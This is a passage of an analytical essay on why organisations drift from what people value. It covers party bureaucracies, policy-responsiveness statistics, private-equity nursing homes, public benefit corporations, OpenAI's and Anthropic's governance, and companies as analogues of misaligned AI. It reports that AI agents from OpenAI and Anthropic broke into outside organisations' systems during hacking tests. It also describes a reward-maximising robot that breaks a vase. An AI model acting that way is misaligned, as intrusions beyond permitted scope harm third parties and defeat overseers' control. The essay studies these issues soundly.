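A party with hundreds of thousands of members cannot decide everything in meetings, so it hires full-time officials. They learn to run campaigns and edit the party's newspapers, and most members are glad to leave the work to them. After some years the officials are hard to replace, and few could earn as good a living elsewhere. They become wary of anything that might get the party banned or empty its funds, including, in a socialist party, the revolution it was supposed to bring about. In August 1914 the deputies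 of Germany's Social Democratic Party voted to fund a war of the kind the party had long promised to resist. Fear for the organisation was one reason, though many ordinary members also supported the war.

Government agencies can last a long time. Herbert Kaufman found that of 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923, 148 were still there in 1973. But he compared only two dates, so he missed agencies that opened and closed in between. David Lewis later found that 62% of agencies created after 1946 were gone by 1997. An agency may also survive because people still need it.

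The best-known exception to Michels's law is the American printers' union that Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two parties competed to lead the union, and incumbents regularly lost. Printers earned nearly as much as their union's officers, so a defeated leader could return to his trade without much hardship. Michels had found a real tendency, but an organisation can weaken it by making office less valuable to its holders.

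### How researchers measure responsiveness

To see how large the resulting gap is, political scientists compare opinion polls with what governments go on to do. As Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, explains, they usually start from a simple equation:

policy = α + β × preferences + e

*Preferences* is public support for a proposal, and *policy* is whether the government adopts it. Responsiveness is β, which is how much the chance of adoption rises with support. The constant α raises or lowers the chance for every proposal, and *e* covers everything else. A government can respond strongly to opinion and still adopt too few proposals. If each extra point of support adds one point to the chance of adoption but α is −20 points, a proposal with 80% support has only a 60% chance.

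Matsusaka (2024) compares legislators with their constituents and finds that how well they match depends far more on ideology than on the other factors he examines. This suggests that voters get representation mainly by electing people who already agree with them, and less by threatening to remove those who do not.

The most influential study of policies is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Gilens had collected 1,779 questions from national surveys conducted between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in policy. He estimated support at different income levels and checked whether each change happened within four years. He and Page used the 50th income percentile to represent average citizens and the 90th to represent economic elites. They added the positions of 43 interest groups, then estimated how strongly the preferences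 of average citizens, elites and interest groups were related to policy, separately and together.

| | Coefficient when considered alone | Coefficient when considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In Gilens and Page's model of US policy, average citizens seem influential when their preferences are considered alone, but their coefficient falls almost to zero once the model includes economic elites and interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" and usually get what they want only when elites want it too. Journalists reported that America was an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used for their result.

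These "elites" are not especially rich. Enns points out that a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Page and Gilens suspect that multimillionaires and billionaires exerted much of the influence they detected, but they cannot test this with their surveys.

### Why two groups that agree are hard to tell apart

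In these data, middle-income Americans' support for a proposal has a correlation of 0.94 with affluent Americans' support. If the two groups agreed on 90 of 100 proposals, a government that always obeyed one group would still give the other what it wanted 90 times. Only the other ten proposals could show which group it obeyed, and a lopsided result among those ten could easily be luck. If the government settled each by tossing a coin, one group or the other would win at least seven of the ten about a third of the time.

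Critics have therefore looked directly at the questions on which the middle and the rich disagree. Bashir (2015) found 185 questions on which majorities of the two groups were on opposite sides, and the middle got its way on 47% of them. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the rich win*, report that the groups agree on more than 90% of questions and that the rich win 53% of the rest. Their victories do not lean consistently left or right, according to a summary by the Institute for Free Speech, an American advocacy group.

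A nearly even score does not prove nearly equal influence, however, because only about a third of the proposals became policy. Suppose the middle opposes change in 60 out of 100 disagreements and favours it in 40. If a government ignored everyone and adopted a third of all proposals, the middle would win 40 of the disagreements where it opposed change and about 13 of those where it favoured change, or about 53 in all. When the two groups disagreed, the middle did oppose change more often than the affluent. A score of 47% could therefore mean that the affluent have some advantage, but not that they always win.

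Bashir also created artificial data in which average citizens had substantial influence, and reported that Gilens and Page's method failed to detect this influence in more than a fifth of trials. Gilens replied that Bashir had kept only about 5% of his artificial datasets, those where the link between citizens' views and policy was unusually weak. Without that filter and one other fault, the method failed in fewer than 1% of trials. Gilens was right that a high correlation makes estimates less precise without biasing them. This answers most of the criticism from Bashir's simulation, but not Bashir's count of disagreements.

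Another weakness is that a badly worded question shifts the answers of both groups, making them look more alike than they are. Gilens and Page estimated how much of the overlap came from such errors and removed it, which lowered the correlation to 0.78. Enns thinks they almost certainly removed too much and shows that their results change with the size of the correction.

### When the groups disagree by degrees

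Gilens had earlier tried to distinguish the influence of middle-income and affluent people by studying only proposals on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), replied that even then the two groups often have the same priorities. In his example, 72% of middle-income people and 60% of affluent people want more money for schools, while 52% and 40% want a higher minimum wage. A politician who listened to either group would start with the schools. Enns calls this "coincidental representation". Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, disagreed that it was an adequate substitute for influence. People who get what they want only because richer people happen to agree will stop getting it if the richer people change their minds.

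In 2026 Enns made a more serious objection to studying only those gaps. Suppose, for example, that the affluent support every proposal either 20 points more or 20 points less than the poor do, and that these two kinds are equally common among proposals that 50% of the poor support.

| Support among the poor | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share adopted if the affluent like the proposal more | 30% | 40% | – |
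| Share adopted if the affluent like it less | – | 20% | 30% |
| Share of all proposals adopted | 30% | 30% | 30% |

In both upper rows, proposals do better when more poor people support them. In the bottom row, support among the poor seems to make no difference. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group disappears in the combined data. In Gilens's data, the coefficient for people at the 10th income percentile was 0.02, compared with 0.46 for those at the 90th. When Enns took account of which group liked each proposal more, the coefficients became 0.33 and 0.31.

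The invented table fits a legislature that gives the poor and the affluent equal weight, if proposals that the affluent prefer also have a ten-point advantage for some other reason, such as business lobbying. It fits equally well if legislators consider only what the affluent want, and proposals with 30%, 50% and 70% support among the affluent have a 20%, 30% and 40% chance of adoption, whatever the poor think. The figures alone cannot show which is true, so they do not establish that the two groups have equal influence. Enns reaches the same conclusion about the real data. In his simulations, his corrected method found apparent responsiveness to the poor even when he had given them no influence.

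Enns therefore prefers to treat the public as a whole. On that basis, public support was related to policy at least as strongly as business groups' positions were (3.11 against 2.37 on a common scale, a difference that could be due to chance). The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”* (2026), asked Enns whether this changed the political conclusion much, since rich people still seem to have more influence. Enns answered that it matters whether politicians ignore most voters completely, because if they do, voters could achieve nothing by becoming more active.

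It is easier to show that policy departs from public opinion than to show whose opinion counts. Bashir reports that when at least 80% of middle-income Americans favoured a change, it happened within four years only 47% of the time, compared with 52% for the affluent. Changes that neither group favoured still happened 23% of the time. Wide support clearly did not guarantee that a policy would be adopted, though these rates are rough because pollsters choose which proposals to ask about and sometimes ask about the same one repeatedly. At least nine of the questions concerned the NAFTA trade agreement.

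### Evidence from Europe

Studies of Germany, the Netherlands and Norway found that policy followed the views of better-off citizens more closely, even though private money plays a smaller part in European elections. These studies would be stronger confirmation if they were all independent of Gilens's method. According to Enns, Wouter Schakel's Dutch study and Ruben Mathisen's Norwegian one analyse preference gaps in the same way as Gilens.

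Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen studied who pays for government transfers in rich democracies and who receives them, rather than relying on opinion polls. They concluded that the middle class had largely protected its interests even as incomes at the top grew. Enns cites a 2024 systematic review of research on unequal responsiveness, by Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard, among the works showing that any advantage for the affluent varies with the place, the party in power and the policy, and that the middle or the poor sometimes do better. There is therefore some evidence from Europe that policy favours the affluent, but no settled estimate of how much.

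### When a government should resist the majority

A government can score low on responsiveness without being at fault. In 1967 the US Supreme Court struck down state laws against interracial marriage. A Gallup poll the following year found that 73% of Americans disapproved of such marriages and 20% approved. A researcher who only compared polls with policy would count the ruling as a failure of representation.

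One defence of the ruling is that the majority was wrong, and that no amount of support would have entitled it to stop two people from marrying. Another is based on the public's own values. People can sincerely support equal rights or free speech and still want an exception for a group they dislike, and they may accept a constitution partly because they know this about themselves. A court that refuses the exception then goes against what the majority currently wants in order to keep a rule that the majority also wants.

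Officials can have other good reasons not to follow a poll. Polls leave out foreigners and future generations, whom a policy may harm. Voters may also want more than a budget can cover, since, as Enns observes, strong majorities could favour more spending on education, defence, health care and social security all at once. Or a minister may know something that the public does not. Edmund Burke had this in mind when he told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that their representative owed them his judgement as well as his effort.

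Officials could use "we know better" to excuse almost anything. Hanna Pitkin proposed a sensible limit in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). A representative may act against people's wishes, but not persistently, and she must be able to explain why doing so serves their interests. It also helps to ask who gains. The judges of 1967 earned no money or votes from their decision, whereas a road department that resurfaces eight miles gets a larger budget, and an airline board that keeps out new carriers pleases the existing ones. No minority's rights depended on the airline fares, so the board could not have justified them by appealing to principle.

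### Governments and companies compared

Taking profit away removes one reason to ignore the public but leaves others. Officials can still benefit personally from a budget or a safe career, and English ministers had their own reasons not to question falling hospital waits. The available figures cannot show whether governments or companies do worse, because the figure for companies measures carbon damage as a share of profit, while the one for governments measures the share of popular proposals that become policy.

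Some of the causes also call for opposite remedies. The coach company that wanted to keep its exhaust filters was under too much pressure from a rival, while Niskanen's road department can overcharge because it has no rival. A second bidder would help the council find out the price of four miles of road, but if the bidders could save money by dumping old asphalt in a stream, the council would also need an inspector.

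Friedman left harms such as pollution largely to governments. Stigler's theory poses a problem for this view because it implies that companies help write the rules that govern them. Airline deregulation and the clean air laws show that companies can fail to get the rules they want, so Friedman's division of labour between companies and governments can work, but only when someone outside the industry pays attention.

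Citizens have some power that outsiders to a company lack. Each adult has one vote, regardless of wealth, and most governments also depend on taxes from their citizens' work. The families who drank water contaminated with PFOA had no vote at DuPont, but they could vote for the politicians who oversaw its regulators. For decades this did them little good because nobody had told them about the contamination.

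## Whether ownership and charters change what an organisation does

If incentives pull organisations away from what people value, a new owner with different incentives should change what an organisation does, even when the building, the customers and most of the staff stay the same. Private equity firms have bought so many American nursing homes that the purchases come close to an experiment on this.

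### Nursing homes bought by private equity

A private equity firm raises money from investors, buys companies largely with borrowed money, and usually sells them after three to seven years. Its managers typically receive 20% of the profit, so they have a stronger reason than most owners to raise a company's value quickly. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied 1,674 nursing homes that such firms bought in 128 deals. The researchers used the records of 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and counted how many died during their stay or in the 90 days after it.

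The buyers prefer large, urban homes with poor ratings, so comparing their homes directly with others would mislead. The researchers therefore compared each home before and after its purchase, and allowed for changes over the same years at other for-profit homes in the area. If deaths rose by one per 100 patients at a home after its sale but by half that at nearby homes, they would attribute only the difference to the new owner.

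Homes also admitted healthier people after a purchase. These patients cost less to look after, and admitting them can hide a decline in care. Without a correction for this, deaths seemed to rise by only 2%. Gupta and colleagues corrected for it by using how far patients lived from a home owned by private equity. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, and this distance seems unrelated to how ill they are.

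Suppose 30% of patients who live near such a home go there, compared with 10% of those who live farther away, and that 17% of the first group die, compared with 16.64% of the second. If the groups are otherwise alike, the extra 20% of patients who went to the home account for the whole 0.36-point gap in death rates. Dividing 0.36 by 0.2 shows that going there raises a patient's chance of dying by 1.8 percentage points.

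The figures in that example are invented, but the real estimate was about the same size. Going to a home owned by private equity raised deaths by 11%. About one in six patients in the study died, so the increase is roughly 18 more deaths per 1,000 patients. The peer-reviewed version, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), gives the same percentage. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, put the increase at 10% and the total at 20,150 lives lost over 12 years.

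Nursing assistants, who do most of the washing, lifting and talking to patients, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a home was bought. The homes employed more registered nurses, who handle medical treatment, and seem to have maintained care for the sickest patients. The extra deaths were mainly among patients at lower risk. A 3% cut in hours seems too small to explain all of them, but patients also reported more pain and moved about less easily, and the homes did worse on official ratings.

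The homes' interest payments also more than tripled under the new owners. In one of the largest deals, the Carlyle Group bought the chain HCR Manorcare in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later it sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion. The chain then had to pay rent on homes it had owned, and it went bankrupt in 2018.

A restaurant owner who did this would probably lose customers. But the government provides about 75% of a nursing home's revenue, at daily rates that do not depend on the quality of care, and earlier research found that patients respond little or not at all to published ratings. Gupta and colleagues note that private equity has improved products and workplace safety in other industries, where buyers can judge what they are getting.

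Other studies of nursing homes have also found less harm. Huang and Bowblis used distance in a similar way to study five chains in Ohio and found little evidence that care had declined, but they looked at long-stay residents and did not study deaths. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that private equity increased the availability of nurses where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced less. During the Covid-19 pandemic, homes owned by private equity did as well as others or better. Gupta and colleagues have the best evidence on deaths, because only their study, among these, combines national data with a correction for changes in the mix of patients. But their result applies to the homes that private equity chose to buy, and a few kinds of patient did slightly better in those homes.

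Gupta and colleagues' study compares one kind of profit-seeking owner with another, so it does not show that charities would do better. In 2009, Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies in the *BMJ* that compared care in non-profit and for-profit nursing homes. In 40 of the studies, every statistically significant difference favoured non-profit homes, while in three, every one favoured for-profit homes. These studies are weaker evidence, because families who choose a non-profit home may differ in other ways from those who do not. Gupta and colleagues also think private equity owners would probably behave better if the government paid for good results. If so, the government could improve care without changing who owns the homes.

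Workers who own a business run it differently from outside investors. Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2006) compared Italian worker co-operatives with conventional firms and found that the co-operatives paid about 14% less but kept employment steadier. That trade-off makes sense for members who fear losing their jobs. Worker ownership gives no particular help to a neighbour who breathes the firm's fumes, because she is not an owner under either arrangement.

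### What a public benefit corporation must do

A company can also keep its owners and change its official aim. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a benefit to the public. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter.

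Being a public benefit corporation matters most when someone offers to buy the company. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, gives the example of Twitter. He argues that Elon Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that the directors had a duty to accept, even if they considered him the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price. Friedman's complaint about executives who spend other people's money is also weaker for these corporations, since investors can read the charter before they buy.

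But few people can enforce the duty. Delaware's statute lets shareholders sue if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The people the charter is supposed to benefit cannot sue under it. If DuPont had been a public benefit corporation, the families who drank PFOA could not have sued its directors for striking the wrong balance unless they owned enough shares.

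Even a shareholder with standing would struggle to win the case, because courts defer to informed and disinterested directors on this balance much as they do under the business judgment rule. Directors must report to shareholders on the public benefit every two years, but the statute requires no outside audit. Since 2020 a simple majority of the votes has usually been enough to turn the company back into an ordinary one. The law therefore gives a good deal of protection to directors who want to serve the public, but does little to press the others to do so.

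### The Business Roundtable's promise

In August 2019, 181 chief executives of large American companies signed a statement from the Business Roundtable, their lobbying group, committing them to deliver value to customers, workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders, but they changed no charters. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked each company who had approved its decision to sign. Only one of the 48 that replied said its board had. Boards normally approve major changes of direction, so the professors inferred that the executives did not expect the statement to change much. They later read the governance documents of more than 100 of the companies and found that most still put shareholders first.

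Defenders of the statement reply that the companies were already treating these groups well, so their boards had nothing new to approve. This would explain the survey, but it would also mean that the statement itself made little difference. Aneesh Raghunandan and Shiva Rajgopal tested the claim about past behaviour and found that signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often than other companies in their industries. Large companies may attract more inspectors, which could account for some of the difference.

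The economist Colin Mayer objected that Bebchuk and Tallarita had defined the idea too weakly. He argued that a company should adopt the purpose of solving people's problems profitably, and that its board should be bound to pursue it. A company can also raise wages without rewriting its governance documents, so the documents do not fully show how it behaves. Still, nobody has shown that signing led the signatories to treat workers or neighbours better.

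Bebchuk and Tallarita attribute this to directors' incentives. Shareholders elect the directors, and much of the directors' pay is in shares. On this account, a company that wants to put a mission first has to change who chooses the directors, as two of the leading AI companies did.

### OpenAI and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped what investors could earn. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and chose their own successors, so investors could not vote them out.

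In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. About 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days the directors reinstated him. All but one of those who had removed him left the board. The directors had complete legal control of the company, but most of its value depended on employees who could leave. Many of them also owned a stake in it. A note in the *Harvard Law Review*, "Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance", calls employees paid in equity "superstakeholders", who are likely to care more about profit than about the social mission. Loyalty to Altman and anger at a decision that the board barely explained probably mattered too.

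The directors may not have been choosing safety over profit when they dismissed Altman. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said later that Altman had withheld information from the board. If she is right, the directors could not do their job, whatever they thought about safety, because they depended on him to tell them what the company was doing.

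### How guardians can defeat their own mission

The usual criticism of directors like OpenAI's is that they will give way to investors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that they may also use their power too freely. They call such directors "self-appointed mission guardians" because they can override investors but answer to nobody. No one can pay these directors by results, since "benefit humanity" has no agreed measure, or dismiss them for a reckless decision. They may therefore harm both the investors and the mission.

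Their main example is the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. The consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to a board whose independent directors would choose their successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about 20 years the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

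Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever went to court. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. The directors had therefore helped to make permanent the sales they had called inconsistent with the mission. Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that guardians will harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians want.

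They see the same pattern at OpenAI. In their summary of the paper on EIN Presswire, they write that the researchers reportedly most concerned with safety, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, eventually left and started competing companies. The board's attempt to assert control may therefore have made OpenAI less safe.

The danger is real, but two cases cannot show how common it is, and both can be read differently. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, but its shares also fell sharply in January 2022 when investors learned of its bid for a large healthcare business. Ben & Jerry's directors may have prevented many smaller departures from the mission in the 20 quiet years, and disputes settled in private leave little evidence either way. Fried disclosed that he had served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

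Fried and Reiter contrast these companies with Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, where the controlling trust or foundation has aims that fit well with those of investors. Bosch and Patagonia also have owners with a mission, but they have no outside investors who could object. A guardian is most likely to cause trouble in a company that needs investors' money for a mission that could cost them a lot, and advanced AI is very expensive to build.

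### OpenAI's restructuring

After Altman's return, OpenAI set out to become a more conventional company. Engadget's *Labor and nonprofit coalition calls on California AG to stop OpenAI* reports that it had two years to convert, or much of the money it had raised could turn into debt. A coalition of charities and unions asked California's attorney general to stop the plan, arguing that OpenAI was failing to protect its charitable assets. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening the nonprofit. Altman told employees in May 2025 that the company was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*.

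Under a compromise reached in October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation without the cap on returns, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The Foundation appoints all the corporation's directors, and its safety committee can block the corporation's actions on safety and security. On those questions the corporation's directors must ignore investors' interests. However, all but one of the Foundation's own directors also sit on the corporation's board, so they are supposed to check a company they help direct.

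Much of this came from officials outside the company. OpenAI needed the approval of the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The law firm Benesch says in *If You Run, I Will Chase* that they used this requirement to obtain safety restrictions, including an independent board member concerned only with safety. Benesch thinks other states are unlikely to repeat this, because it depended on OpenAI's unusual structure. A company that had been for-profit from the start would not have needed permission.

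### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, also describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they elect a majority of the board.

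The details narrow that majority. According to Boston 25 News, the board has seven seats.

| Seats | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust alone |
| 3 | Other shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |
| 1 | The trust nominates, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must agree |

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that if the trustees wanted to replace Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, they could not dismiss him directly and would have to act through the directors. They can fill three seats with people who share their view, but they need a fourth vote. It would have to come from one of the shareholders' directors or from the seventh director, whom the founders have a say in appointing and removing. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) adds that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president,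 will sit on the committee that has to consent.

Fried and Reiter pointed out another limit before Anthropic filed, which is that a large enough majority of shareholders can end the trust and remove its directors. They think this "kill switch" makes a repeat of Ben & Jerry's much less likely, though they accept that it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. The founders may be the ones who use it, rather than investors. Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) is that they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Mission and profit would then both depend heavily on what the seven founders want, at least until most of them leave.

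Outside shareholders have little power to force Anthropic to put profit first, since the founders can outvote them on most matters. But the company needs to keep its revenue growing to meet its spending commitments, whoever elects its directors. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. The share sale on 19 November 2026 raised about $79 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

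### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic also promised, in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It removed this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could drop the pledge without asking its shareholders because it was in a company policy, not the charter.

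Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its place in safety research. This is the selection argument applied to AI. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that if only one or two companies have guardians, "unguarded" rivals will take up whatever profitable work those companies give up.

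The reasoning is sound if rivals would go ahead and are nearly as capable. But a pledge with this exception constrains a company least in a close race, when the company has most reason to cut corners. Each developer can also use the same excuse about the others, so none pauses even if all would prefer to. Some employees and customers may have chosen Anthropic partly because of the original promise, which mattered to them only if the company would keep it even to its own disadvantage.

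Several companies nonetheless paused some of their work later that year. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then suspended part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations during tests, and in August the company announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported a further pause at OpenAI in September, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model due for release in October.

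The companies gave up something real by pausing, and their pauses show that a company may stop without a standing pledge to do so. The pauses are weaker evidence that a charter leads a company to pause. The companies had just learned that their systems could break into other people's computers, so carrying on would have exposed them to lawsuits and regulators. A company that cared only about profit might also have paused. Meta has no public benefit charter, and Mark Zuckerberg said in September that it too had delayed a model over safety and security.

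On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that urged the whole industry to slow down. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes his view that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The only proposal Anthropic committed to without waiting for other companies was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the other proposals have to be industry-wide. Later in September six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

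The call for coordination fits the reason Anthropic gave in February, because a slowdown that binds every developer would not give the lead to the least careful ones. But a company that mainly wanted to hold back its rivals might make the same proposal. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei went further and promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said. He made no exception for the case where competitors carry on. However, this was a chief executive's statement, and the written policy that made a similar promise had lasted less than three years.

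### Who can hold AI companies to their missions

On the day of Anthropic's listing, the AI Now Institute, which researches AI and the public interest, published the most thorough criticism of these arrangements, Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026). It compares Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Lévesque finds that all three promise to benefit humanity but resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests, whatever their structure. She attributes this largely to the amount of money they need to raise.

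The similarity between the three companies is good evidence against relying on a charter alone. It is weaker evidence that structure makes no difference, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without its nonprofit, and the attorneys general obtained their safety conditions only because the nonprofit existed. Anthropic also clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over agreements on military use, as Moran mentions. A desire for short-term revenue does not easily explain that dispute, although a reputation for caution may help Anthropic's business later.

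In *Coming Soon* (2026), her announcement of the report, Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put mission before profit, but also to give outsiders new ways to press for the mission, such as shareholder activism. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, a pension fund could easily afford about 24,100 shares, worth $2 million, which would be enough to sue over how the directors balance mission and profit. Winning a vote would be harder, because the founders' 50.1% voting power extends to shareholder proposals.

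Another is securities law. If a company falsely told investors that it tested every model for dangerous abilities before release, those who lost money when this came out could claim damages. They would have a much weaker case over a promise to "benefit humanity", because courts tend to treat vague assurances as ordinary optimism. Gadinis expects more from the questions that listed companies have to answer, which could matter a good deal given how long DuPont's neighbours went without information.

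People with no shares have to rely on other laws. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to stop them developing systems that spread the means to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). The nonprofits treat the companies alike whether or not their charters promise to benefit humanity, so the case does not depend on such a promise.

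The law professors Fan and Nguyen would instead amend corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. Anthropic already has one. A legal requirement would cover companies whose founders have no interest in a mission, and complying would not put any of them at a disadvantage to a rival. But if each board chose the committee's members and decided what to tell them, the committee could know as little as OpenAI's directors say they knew in 2023.

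## Whether companies are a good model for misaligned AI

Some writers describe companies as a kind of AI. In December 2017 the science fiction writer Charles Stross told a hackers' conference in Leipzig that companies are "very old, very slow AIs". The published text, *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), compares them with the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The maximiser is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and it turns everything within reach into them, regardless of the effect on people.

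Companies sell very different things, but Stross notes that they all need revenue to survive. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Stross does not think any single company behaves quite like the paperclip maximiser, but he thinks car makers, oil companies, road builders and insurers come closer when taken together as a system. Accidents in that system kill about 1.25 million people a year.

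Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, published a similar essay in BuzzFeed the same month, and the blog post *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) quotes it at length. Chiang started from Elon Musk's example of an AI so intent on picking strawberries that it covers the Earth with strawberry fields. He used to find it odd that such a clever system could not consider whether this was a good idea. Then he realised that companies show the same "complete lack of insight". Their managers are capable of insight, but he argued that capitalism does not reward them for using it. Salon (2017) quotes his view that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Boing Boing (2017) reported that Stross also thought technology executives were projecting fears about their own businesses onto computers.

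The publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) later argued in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* that directors and executives so often fail to restrain their company because it pays them in shares and options. This gives them the same "reward function" (the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training) as the company they are meant to control. *Maximizing paper clips*, another article from his publishing company, warns that financial software may do more damage when it works properly than when it fails, because it raises share prices without regard to anything else.

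People draw different conclusions from this comparison. Some take misaligned companies as evidence that misaligned AI is a real possibility. Others conclude that companies are the real danger and that AI is a distraction. More hopeful people reply that governments have kept companies more or less under control and can do the same with AI.

### Whether misaligned companies make misaligned AI plausible

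The argument that misaligned AI is plausible has two premises. One is that some companies persistently act against what most people value, even though people design and run them. The other is that they do so partly for reasons that would also apply to AI systems. If both are true, well-meaning people could build an AI system that does the same.

The DuPont case is enough to establish the first premise, which requires only that some companies behave this way. The second premise holds for some causes but not others. A bonus for punctuality leads drivers to pass crowded stops, and a program rewarded for punctuality might learn to do the same. But the depot manager overpays for repairs because his brother owns the garage, and an AI system has no family to favour. Competition mainly puts pressure on the companies that develop AI, and it affects the systems through what those companies choose to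 build.

Companies also show that understanding what people value doesn't guarantee acting on it. DuPont's executives understood that their medical and legal departments wanted them to stop using PFOA, and they carried on. An AI system could likewise understand what people really wanted and disregard it, which answers the common objection that any system clever enough to be dangerous would have that understanding. Chiang used the comparison with companies to dismiss fears about AI, but here it supports them.

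In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang, Scott Alexander classed companies and future AI systems together as "non-human optimizers", which pursue one goal and ignore most of what people value. But he warned against taking the comparison too far. The comparison cannot show how likely misaligned AI is or how much harm it would do, and DuPont's treatment of its neighbours, for example, does not show whether an AI system could threaten everyone.

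### Instructions that leave things out

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield identified one cause of misalignment that companies and AI systems share. Economists have long accepted that contracts are incomplete. People cannot foresee everything that might happen, and some of what they can foresee is too expensive to write down or impossible to prove in court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function is incomplete for similar reasons.

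"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" discusses a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, whose designer did not think to mention a vase in the way. Suppose the robot gets one point per box, and each trip takes 50 seconds if it goes straight through the vase or 60 seconds if it goes round. In an hour it can earn 72 points by going straight and 60 by going round, so it breaks the vase. A 20-point penalty for breaking the vase would solve that problem, but the designer would need a separate penalty for each other thing the robot might harm, such as a lamp or a cat.

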